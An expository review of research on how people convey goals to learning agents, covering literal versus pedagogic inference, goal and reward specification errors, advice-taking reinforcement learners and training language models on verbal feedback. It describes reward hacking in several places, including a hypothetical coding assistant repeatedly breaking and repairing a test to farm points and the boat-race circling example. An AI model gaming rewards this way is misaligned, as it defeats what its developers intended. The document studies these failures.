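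Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and starts out treating both answers as equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, gives a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, is certain the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking home.

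Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never the less harmful of the two. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, with the subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

- The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person.
- The second holds because a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who doesn't.
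- The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

A literal robot with a pedagogic partner does at least as well on any task as a pedagogic robot with a literal partner. If the robot has no idea which kind of partner it has, reading them literally is safer.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so a robot had eight possible reward functions to choose between. Some participants were told only to score points, and the others knew that a learner would watch them and earn them a bonus. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who *were* trying to teach, although not by a statistically significant amount.

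Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in those simulations, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

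Giving the robot a mixture of the two models, as a better model of the person, made no difference. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. For example, it might predict most of a person's route more accurately but be less accurate at the few turns that depend on whether the person thinks purple tiles are dangerous.

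A listener can misread what a speaker leaves out. Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant to "update the February test". A pragmatic assistant may conclude that the other tests are correct, because a developer who wanted them changed would have said so. If the developer has not looked at the other tests, the assistant has drawn a false conclusion from an accurate instruction. Similarly, a designer may give lava no penalty because the robot is heatproof, and inverse reward design would then make the robot take needless detours around it.

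### How much does inferring the horizon help?

Sumers and colleagues designed their forager with this objection in mind. It considers several kinds of guide and uses the advice to judge how likely each one is. In their experiment, it did better this way than with either fixed assumption about the guide. Even with a fixed assumption, it earned more than it did by reading the advice literally, unlike in Milli and Dragan's data.

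The difference may come from the kind of message. Someone walking across a grid is also trying to score points, so much of the route may have nothing to do with teaching. Someone giving advice has little reason to speak except to inform the listener, so it is safer to assume they chose their words deliberately. The pragmatic forager also had more to gain, because a literal reading of an instruction leaves out nearly everything it implies about later patches.

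This is only a partial remedy. The forager was uncertain about just one number, and the correct value was among the six it considered. It lost reward because it wasn't also uncertain about whether guides exaggerate. The researchers also chose the setting for how consistently guides pick the best advice by trying ten values on the participants' own advice, though the forager beat the literal one at every value, earning at least 0.85 against 0.79. But participants had just 25 messages to choose from and knew exactly how many patches each tourist would visit. A developer typing a request has far more ways to phrase it and may have no clear idea of how long the assistant will work alone.

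### Language models as listeners

Developers usually rely on training text and later feedback to teach a chat model to interpret requests, rather than programming the three equations into it. The results vary, and *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes many models as defaulting to literal readings when the meaning depends on context.

In some of these failures, the model may have understood what the speaker meant. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could recover what the sender of a message was trying to achieve even when the message never stated it. All six models represented this intention, but three failed to act on it by default. The cause may be partly habit, such as how readily a model offers feedback, and not just a lack of ability. A user who sees only a literal reply can't tell whether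 the model missed the intention or registered it without using it.

Models can be trained to infer what a speaker meant. *PragReST* (2026) teaches models to reason about what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else, using examples that the models generate themselves. This shifts them from literal readings towards intended ones, but it also makes them rely more on their assumptions about speakers. Milli and Dragan's result is a reason to be cautious about that reliance.

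A wrong inference does less harm if the agent can cancel it. This is straightforward in the Rational Speech Acts model, because the literal meaning is a separate component that remains when the inference fails. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) points out that models trained end to end lack this separation, and investigates whether they can cancel one inference while keeping the rest of an instruction. For example, if the developer adds "actually, all the tests are out of date", the assistant should drop its inference that some were up to date but still remember which function it was asked to repair.

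## Do people make fewer mistakes with goals or with reward numbers?

Even an agent that interprets messages perfectly will go wrong if the person states the goal badly. Researchers measure how often people make these expression errors by giving them a task to specify and checking what behaviour the specification would produce.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this question with 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half of them watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car fetching a passenger. After each video, they had to specify an objective that would make the machine behave the same way. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. To set a *goal*, participants chose the facts that should be true at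 the end. To set a *reward*, they filled in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, an entry of 50 might mean the robot earned 50 points if it ended the task while holding the suitcase.

These 15 people specified all three tasks both as goals and as reward tables. The other 15 did the reverse, picking which of three videos matched a given goal or reward table. Two smaller follow-ups repeated the first exercise with changes.

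| Exercise | Answers of each kind | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Specifying, after videos that highlighted facts becoming false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Specifying the suitcase task only, with one score per fact | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, people did much worse with goals than with reward numbers, although the researchers had expected them to do better. The most common mistake was to include *intermediate facts* in the goal, which become true along the way and then false again. Someone who sees the robot pick up a suitcase and put it down in another room might list both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is on the floor". No state satisfies both, so the robot can't achieve the goal. The same mistake is less serious in a reward table, because points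 for picking up the suitcase needn't stop the robot from going on to deliver it.

The marking also favoured rewards. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, but a reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video earned the maximum, even if other behaviours earned it too. Even a table of zeros is a correct reward under the paper's formal definition, since it makes all behaviours equally good. Four of the 45 rewards allowed other behaviours, and counting those four as wrong lowers the share of correct rewards from 47% to 38%.

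In the first follow-up, the new videos helped people notice which facts were no longer true at the end, and the difference between goals and rewards shrank to one answer out of 15. That follow-up had only five participants and the second had 15, so a moderate advantage for either format could easily have gone undetected.

Specifying goals was clearly less work than specifying rewards. People took 82 seconds on average for a goal and 149 for a reward, and they rated the workload at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards on a scale from 0 to 20. When they only had to predict behaviour, neither time nor workload differed significantly. Yet 87% of participants in both exercises said goals were easier, so people's sense of how easy a format is doesn't reliably indicate how accurately they use it.

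Neither format was ordinary language. Most people would describe the suitcase video as a sequence, such as "pick up the suitcase, take it to the other room and put it down". Mentioning the intermediate step is harmless there because the listener can tell that the person holds the suitcase before putting it down. The typical goal error may therefore come from having to describe a sequence as a final state, and might not occur in written requests.

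Choosing from a list also prevents some errors that people make when they write freely. In the deep research study by Wen and colleagues, people's first questions usually lacked something they later added. In Rani and colleagues' study, however, participants added unnecessary facts more often than they omitted necessary ones. The list of seven facts showed them everything they might want to mention. The video also showed them exactly what to ask for, so they never had to work out what they wanted or what should happen in a situation they hadn't seen.

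### Rewards as messages

Another limit Rani and colleagues mention is that their machines couldn't get stuck in loops. Rewarding intermediate steps is much riskier when an agent can repeat them.

The risk of mistakes depends on what people mean by a reward. A teacher who expects a learner to maximise reward has to make sure that the intended behaviour earns the highest total, while one who uses each reward to mean "that step was right" only has to judge each step correctly. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a task in which the two approaches lead to different results.

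Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner, up two squares and then right two squares, to a house in the top right corner. It had to stay out of a garden that filled the four squares at the bottom right. After each move, the participant could respond on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (1), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5.

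Suppose an owner praises a dog for every correct step, including a step out of the garden, scolds it for every wrong one, and gives it treats when it enters the house. The dog can enter the house, or it can turn away just before reaching it and walk back through the garden to the start.

| Route | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 | 2.5 |
| One lap through the garden | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 |
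| One lap, then home | 1 + 2.5 | 3.5 |

Each lap adds another point, so a dog that maximises its total should keep circling for as long as it can. If there is no time limit, the best choice depends on how much the dog values later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 and going straight home about 2.5. With γ = 0.9, the two values are almost equal, at 2.04 and 2.08. The owner has created the same problem as the designers of the boat race, although each response was a fair comment on the step.

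A developer could do this to the coding assistant by giving it a point whenever a failing test starts to pass. If the assistant loses no points for breaking a test, it can score higher by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function than by repairing it once.

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to every possible move on the grid. Their responses to the six steps of the garden lap added up to +1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues also asked participants which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing. Based partly on these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would benefit from repeating. Sixteen people rewarded almost any step along the path, even away from the house, so a dog could gain reward by walking back and forth. Most of them had correctly described the goal of reaching the house before they started.

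People might use praise as a message and biscuits as an incentive, so another experiment tested them separately. One group could only scold or praise, and the other could only use physical responses such as shocks, rubs and biscuits. In the first group, 35 of 40 people created profitable loops, and in the second, 36 of 40 did.

Owners can also prevent loops by giving fewer rewards once a dog has learned the task. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), people trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. After two perfect days, the dog walked the garden lap, and 24 of 37 people still gave the lap a positive total. After seven perfect days in a version from the 2019 experiments, the average total for the lap was no longer clearly above zero, though people still rewarded the correct steps along the path.

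### When the learner takes the rewards literally

The later experiments used real learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms were built to maximise reward, while others treated each response as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. Each of three experiments had 180 participants, and in one the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog. People taught every type of learner to stay on the path. They also taught the learners that treated responses as evidence to go all the way to the house, but the reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise on the path without entering the house.

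The participants didn't respond by reducing their rewards for intermediate steps. In one experiment, they gave slightly more reward for these steps to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were especially good at exploiting it. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to be worse at learning the task.

A simulated teacher that punished mistakes and gave a reward only for reaching the house succeeded with every type of learner, so the problem was people's feedback, not the task, and it affected only some learners. The participants made an expression error if a reward is by definition a quantity to maximise. But if a reward is a message about the last step, they expressed themselves well and the error was in how the algorithm interpreted their feedback.

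Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners should treat rewards from people as information. Suppose a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The student may come to value clear writing and keep at it after the mentor stops reading the work, whereas a student who only wanted praise would have no reason to continue. Ho and colleagues note that when people tried to train reward-maximising machines in the past, the machines often unlearned what they had first been taught or picked up behaviour that the trainers failed to notice.

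### Experts make a similar mistake

People training a virtual dog may not know that the learner adds up its rewards. Specialists in reinforcement learning know this, but many still write rewards as if each state counted separately.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to specify a task and train an agent on it within an hour. The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

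The simplest correct reward gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for each hungry step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward that failed to specify the task. With at least some placements of the food and water, the behaviour that earned the most reward didn't keep the agent fed.

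One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was somewhat better than being only thirsty.

| State | Expert's reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The agent does best under this ranking by staying at the water and drinking forever, which earns it 0.3 points on nearly every step, even though the ranking looks sensible. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 point per step until it gets back to the water. Of the 30 experts, 83% ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Expertise doesn't eliminate this kind of error, but the tasks are too different to compare these experts with the novices in *Goals vs. Rewards*.

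Most experts in the experiment worked by trial and error, writing a reward, training an agent and adjusting the numbers based on how well it did. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward this way. An agent's performance depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so this process can produce an *overfit* reward, which works well with one algorithm or setting and badly with others. Booth and colleagues trained agents on one reward from the study using two standard algorithms. Of a million training steps, the agents were free of hunger for about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with the other.

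Fifteen of 22 experts overfit their rewards, by the researchers' measure. These 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least when the food and water were close together. The researchers counted a final reward as overfit if one that the expert had abandoned did much better with any of three standard algorithms. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because each abandoned reward had three chances to do better. Overfitting is also different from stating the wrong goal, since a reward can specify a task correctly and still be hard for some algorithms to learn from. Still, it means that a successful training run is weak evidence that the reward specifies what the designer meant.

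### Explaining a rule in one's own words

None of these participants could describe what they wanted in their own words. People in the mushroom experiment also chose their advice from menus. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) let teachers write freely and compared their messages with demonstrations.

Participants played a game in pairs, with one as the teacher and the other as the learner. The learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. Some shapes added a point and others subtracted one, according to a rule that the learner didn't know. The teacher could see the points and, after each of ten rounds, either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. The learners then said what they thought each kind of shape was worth.

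Learners understood the rules better from language than from demonstrations, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complex. For example, a teacher could write that filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones were good, but could only demonstrate this by collecting some of them. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulated agents, where demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language worked better for harder ones.

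The advantage disappeared when teachers couldn't see the features that mattered. In a second experiment, some teachers saw only where the good and bad shapes were, without their colour, shape or filling. They had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help much in the next round. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because most teachers collected the most valuable shapes they could reach.

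An earlier paper, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), measured how much this lowers scores in a similar game. The table shows the average final scores.

| Teaching method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Players without a teacher, who learned only from their own scores, also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the relevant features was no better on average than no teaching. Someone who directs an AI agent may be in a similar position to that teacher. If a developer doesn't know how the agent's files are organised, an instruction about "the second file" may point to the wrong one. A test of the finished program doesn't require the developer and the agent to describe the files in the same way.

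Learners who could see their scores averaged 59 unaided and 100 with good explanations. The game calculated those scores perfectly, so the experiment shows how much explanations can add to a correct score. It doesn't show whether people make more mistakes when they write explanations or when they design scores.

### What a direct comparison would need

There is fairly strong evidence that people make mistakes when they express goals as rewards. People who haven't studied reinforcement learning often reward good steps in a way that reduces the incentive to finish the task, and experts make related mistakes. Structured goals are quicker to write than rewards, but there is little evidence that people get them right more often. Researchers have studied what people leave out when they state goals in free language, but they have no error rate to compare with the one for rewards.

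To compare the two methods, researchers could give people the same intentions and ask some to write a request in their own words and others to design a reward. They could then test both in familiar situations and in ones the writers hadn't considered, such as when the food and water are in new places. A computer can work out the best behaviour under a reward, but a reader has to interpret a request and may misunderstand it, so it can be hard to tell whether the writer or the reader made the mistake. Showing the request to several people could help. If most of them understand it as the writer intended and the agent doesn't, the agent has misread it. If they all misunderstand it in the same way, the writer probably expressed it badly.

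## What do agents learn from advice and corrections that scores do not teach?

A person who states a goal badly can often correct it by commenting on what the agent does next. Researchers have built agents that learn from such comments since at least the early 1990s, usually to help the agents learn from reward. As a result, we know much more about how comments affect the speed of learning than about whether they give the agent the right goal.

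### Advice that experience can overrule

Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) described an agent that learns from reward while a person watches and occasionally makes suggestions. The person writes each suggestion in a simple programming language, and the system builds it into the neural network that the agent uses to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Later rewards adjust the added part along with the rest of the network, so experience can refine the advice. Their *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996) reported that good advice significantly increased agents' expected reward at any stage of training, and that further advice could increase it again.

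*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) used a simpler mechanism in RoboCup, a simulated football game. Three keepers tried to keep the ball away from two takers on a 20-metre square, and earned a constant reward while they succeeded. A keeper with the ball could hold it or pass, and learned to estimate how long its team would keep possession after each choice. When advice applied, the program added 2 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2 from the value of a discouraged one.

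Suppose a keeper values passing at 10 and holding at 9. Advice to hold adds 2 to the value of holding, making it 11, so the keeper holds. If holding is really worth only 9, learning gradually lowers the keeper's own estimate to 7, which brings the total with the advice down to 9. The keeper then goes back to passing, even though the program still adds 2 for holding.

The researchers tried four pieces of advice that came to mind as they watched the players. Two clearly lengthened possession: holding the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres, and passing to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field. Passing when the path to a teammate was clear helped less, and avoiding passes along the edge did not help consistently. To the researchers' surprise, the two best pieces improved how well the players eventually played but not how fast they learned. Combining pieces of advice usually helped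 less than using one alone, perhaps because conflicting recommendations cancelled each other out.

These players received rules in a formal language. A separate program learned to translate English into that language, but it translated only about a third of new sentences completely correctly. A player advised in English would therefore have received some rules with translation errors.

Both systems treat advice as a starting point. An agent could instead treat it as a command or a hint, and the choice matters most when the advice is wrong.

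| Advice treated as | Effect on the agent | If the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A command | It must take the recommended action | It repeats the mistake until someone withdraws the advice |
| A starting point | It begins with a preference for the action, which experience can change | It does worse at first, then recovers if the reward exposes the mistake |
| A hint | It tries the action early but relies on its own estimates | It wastes some attempts |

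Torrey, Walker and colleagues built a system that turned what an agent had learned in one task into advice for another. In the new task, the agent started from this advice and could refine or discard it, whereas the literal mushroom forager treated its instructions as commands.

An agent that can discard bad advice can also discard good advice if its reward is wrong. If someone had advised the agent in the boat race not to circle in the lagoon, it would eventually have unlearned the advice, because circling earned more points than racing. Only a command would have kept it from circling, and the agent would have had to obey a mistaken command too.

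### Working out a reward from free comments

One way to avoid this problem is to learn the reward itself from what a person says. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) did this with a game much like the one in *Show or tell?*. In this version, each coloured shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, and every teacher used chat messages.

Their program gives each message a sentiment, positive or negative, and works out which shapes it concerns. It then looks for values that would explain the sentiment:

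sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + random error

Here w₁ is the value of the first kind of shape, and f₁ is the share of the message that concerns it. The shares depend on the type of message.

| Message | What the program takes it to concern |
|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Everything the learner just collected |
| "Top left would have been better" | The objects in the top left corner |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Light-blue squares |

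Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of +17. With the researchers' settings, the learner raises its estimate from 0 to about 20 for pink squares and about 7 for yellow circles, even if yellow circles lose points. A numerical score of 17 would mislead the learner in the same way. If the teacher adds "I think Yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −16, the estimate for yellow circles falls to about −9.

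Sumers and colleagues first collected messages from 104 pairs of people. Teachers praised or criticised the learner's behaviour in 63% of rounds, described the shapes in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in 6%. They tended to describe the shapes early on and switch to praise as the learner improved. Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

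| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on earlier games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Person | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program treated a message with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as mild praise, and treated shapes the teacher didn't mention as unimportant. These assumptions brought its performance close to that of the human learners, who had the advantage of also seeing their scores.

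No learner received only numbers, so the experiment doesn't directly compare language with reward. The closest comparison is a test that replayed one type of message at a time. The pragmatic program scored 50.4% when it learned only from praise and criticism, which resemble a score, and 58.2% when it learned only from descriptions. The literal program scored 38.7% and 40.6%, respectively, so a learner may need to interpret descriptions pragmatically to learn much more from them than from praise and criticism.

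The researchers kept irrelevant and frustrated messages in the data, and the programs still learned. But the neural network misread messages saying that a kind of shape was bad, because teachers rarely wrote such messages. An agent that has seen few warnings may be especially likely to misunderstand them.

### Training language models on comments

A language model can often correct an answer after reading a comment on it, but the benefit ends with the conversation unless training changes the model's weights. Researchers usually compare methods that train on comments with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a standard way of training on scores. The model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt has an *advantage*:

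advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 and each failure's is −0.25. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also makes the correct steps in a failed attempt less likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

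*Imitation learning from language feedback*, which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023, was an early alternative. A person comments on the model's answer, the model writes several revisions, and a second model picks one that follows the comment well. Training then maximises

log p(revision | original request)

This formula doesn't include the comment, so the model learns to give the better answer without it. The method has been applied to summaries and computer programs. On summaries, one round of the method did worse than generating 64 candidates and using a reward model to choose among them.

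### Learning which answers earn which comments

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, kept the comment in the formula. Their *feedback-conditional policy* learns from good and bad answers alike by maximising

log p(answer | request, comment)

The model learns what sort of answer earns "correct and clear" and what sort earns "incoherent". A user then puts a favourable comment in front of a new request, and the model writes an answer to match. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to

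p(answer | request) × p(favourable comment | request, answer)

Suppose the original model writes a careful proof 10% of the time and a sloppy one 90% of the time. A reviewer praises 80% of the careful proofs and 10% of the sloppy ones. Praised careful proofs then make up 8% of all proofs, and praised sloppy ones make up 9%, so a request for a praiseworthy proof produces a careful one 47% of the time (8/17). In a second stage, the model writes new answers this way, receives comments on them, and trains on the results.

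Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using comments written by GPT-5-nano. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO reached 38.4% using scores from GPT-5-nano. On general reasoning, the comment-based method averaged 47.8% and the best score-based method averaged 47.5%. Comments therefore produced about the same accuracy as scores. After its first stage alone, the comment-based method reached only 28.8% on mathematics, compared with 30.4% for a model trained only on correct answers.

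The trained model learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent and unfocused. An ordinary chat version of the model scored about 77% with either comment.

### Using a comment to find the mistake

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used feedback to identify which parts of an answer to change. After the model answers a question, a copy of it rereads the answer with the feedback in its input. At each position, this *self-teacher* estimates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training then moves the original model's estimates, made without the feedback, towards the self-teacher's. It minimises

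sum over positions of KL(estimates without feedback ‖ estimates with feedback)

where KL is the same divergence that Gao and colleagues used to measure distance from a starting policy.

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher lowers the probability of the code that makes the range include n, but changes little else. With GRPO, a score of zero would have counted equally against every token.

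Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of 131 competitive programming problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. The feedback on these problems included error messages and failed tests. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Training on the self-teacher's successful answers, a method similar to imitation learning from language feedback, reached 42.7%.

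Some of this gain came from locating mistakes and some from the content of the feedback. When the researchers averaged the self-teacher's judgements into one number per attempt, the gain shrank, but the model still did better than with GRPO. A model can therefore learn more from a single number if that number draws on the feedback.

Feedback is most useful when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine problems that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the model's input. On one problem, only self-distillation succeeded. It took 321 attempts, and a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model nothing during the first 320.

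The method depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. When the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, the method did worse than GRPO. Training also eventually diverged when the self-teacher's weights changed as fast as the learner's. The best accuracy in that case was 36%, compared with 49% to 51% with a frozen or slowly changing self-teacher.

### Combining comments with reward

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* presents two methods for a model that gets comments during training but not afterwards. In both, the model answers a question, reads a comment and revises its answer. The first method trains the model to give the revision straight away, by increasing

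A × log p(revision | original question)

where the advantage A is the revision's reward minus the average reward for first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and comments lead to four correct revisions. Each revision then has an advantage of 0.75. If the researchers had subtracted the revisions' own average instead, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the revisions even though it still fails three times out of four without help.

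The second method also trains the model to predict the comment. It maximises the total reward over both attempts, plus a small multiple of

log p(comment | question, answer)

A model that can predict the feedback "you have contradicted the second statement" has to represent something about the contradiction, even if it has never solved the puzzle. It can also comment on its own answers when nobody else is there to give feedback.

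The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with comments from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows results for first attempts, without comments. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. In the last two rows, a language model scored the writing out of 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Imitating revisions | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
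| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Other writing (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In some tasks, a model trained only on reward can get stuck on a bad strategy, such as claiming that every problem is impossible. Comments helped the model abandon that strategy by explaining what was wrong. A method that learned from the comments did worse when each one was replaced with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect".

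That comparison shows that the content of the comments mattered. But some of that content came from a commenter nearly 30 times the learner's size, so part of the gain may be due to a more capable teacher rather than to language itself. The self-distillation experiments avoid this problem because their feedback came from running the code and from the model's own successful attempts.

### What the scores still do

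Luo and colleagues present their method as learning without scores, and its formula contains none, but scores helped choose the training data. The other methods also depend on a score or ranking at some stage.

| Method | Role of the comment | Role of the score or ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning from language feedback | Guides the revision | Selects which revision to imitate |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Describes the answer to write | Selects the favourable comments and a mix of right and wrong answers |
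| Self-distillation | Changes the self-teacher's estimates | Identifies successful attempts to show the self-teacher |
| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | Guides the revision, or is itself something to predict | Sets the advantage of each revision |

Much of what an agent learns can come from the score. In a comparison of different kinds of feedback, Hübotter and colleagues' model reached 39.9% with only the output from running its code, 42.6% with only its own successful attempts as examples, and 48.3% with both. The self-teacher could use those examples only because tests had identified them as successful.

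A score can also protect the model from a bad comment. If a comment leads to a wrong revision in the example above, the revision's advantage is −0.25, so training makes it less likely. Maclin and Shavlik's agent had the same protection and the same weakness. If the reward is flawed, training will favour revisions that exploit the flaw. Self-distillation has no such direct check. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding the GRPO advantage to their method, which helped their weakest model but slightly hurt stronger ones.

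### Faster learning is not the same as a better goal

The evidence that language feedback can speed up learning is fairly strong and fits Xu and colleagues' theory. The gains are large on tasks where success is rare and a comment can identify the mistake. They are smaller in mathematics and can disappear if the model is too weak to use the feedback.

These experiments barely test whether comments mislead agents less than rewards do. In mathematics and programming, researchers measured success by correct answers or passed tests, and the reward usually measured much the same thing. A better result therefore means that the model reached the goal sooner or more often. To find out which misleads agents less, researchers would need tasks where unintended behaviour also earns a high reward or a favourable comment.

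Luo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. During training, GPT-5-nano scored their model lower than the GRPO model, although the two were about equally accurate. They take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. The gap does suggest that their model was less closely fitted to what GPT-5-nano scores highly, but the GRPO model was hardly less accurate, so the closer fit had done little harm. The comments and scores also came from the same model, so any mistake in its judgement could affect both.

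Biased comments could mislead a model just as biased scores do. Suppose the reviewer of proofs is impressed by confidence and praises 90% of the sloppy proofs but only 40% of the careful ones. Asking the model for a proof that would earn praise would then reduce the share of careful proofs from 10% to about 5%. A reward of 1 for praise and 0 for criticism would also push the model toward sloppy proofs. Luo and colleagues assume that comments are not deceptive. Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback may prevent learning, but did not test this. The experiments with text feedback also leave noisy and subjective comments for future work.

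There is a little evidence on milder flaws. When Luo and colleagues replaced detailed reviews with the vaguer, more emotional comments of a typical user, average accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the original 27.0%. Li and colleagues' film-recommendation agent also did worse with corrupted constraints, even though it checked each one before adopting it.

Accurate praise can also cause problems when a model trains on it repeatedly. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, some of the favourable comments called answers concise. The model then wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and trained on those answers. Its answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. This resembles over-optimising a reward, although no formula rewarded brevity. When the researchers removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

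## What happens when words are turned into a reward and optimised?

Suppose the developer wants the coding assistant to explain each repair clearly to the accounts department. No automated test can check this, and the developer has no time to score thousands of explanations. A common solution is to write the request as a sentence, have a model score each explanation against it, and train the assistant using the scores as its reward.

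### Learning to recognise what a sentence asks for

Early versions of this method trained the scoring model on examples. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) used a small simulated grid where an agent could carry coloured blocks. An instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks" has many correct results, and writing a program to recognise them all would take a lot of work. So the researchers collected examples of instructions paired with finished arrangements, and trained a reward model to distinguish these from the states the agent reached. The agent earned a reward of 1 whenever the model gave its current state a more than 50% chance of satisfying the instruction, and 0 otherwise.

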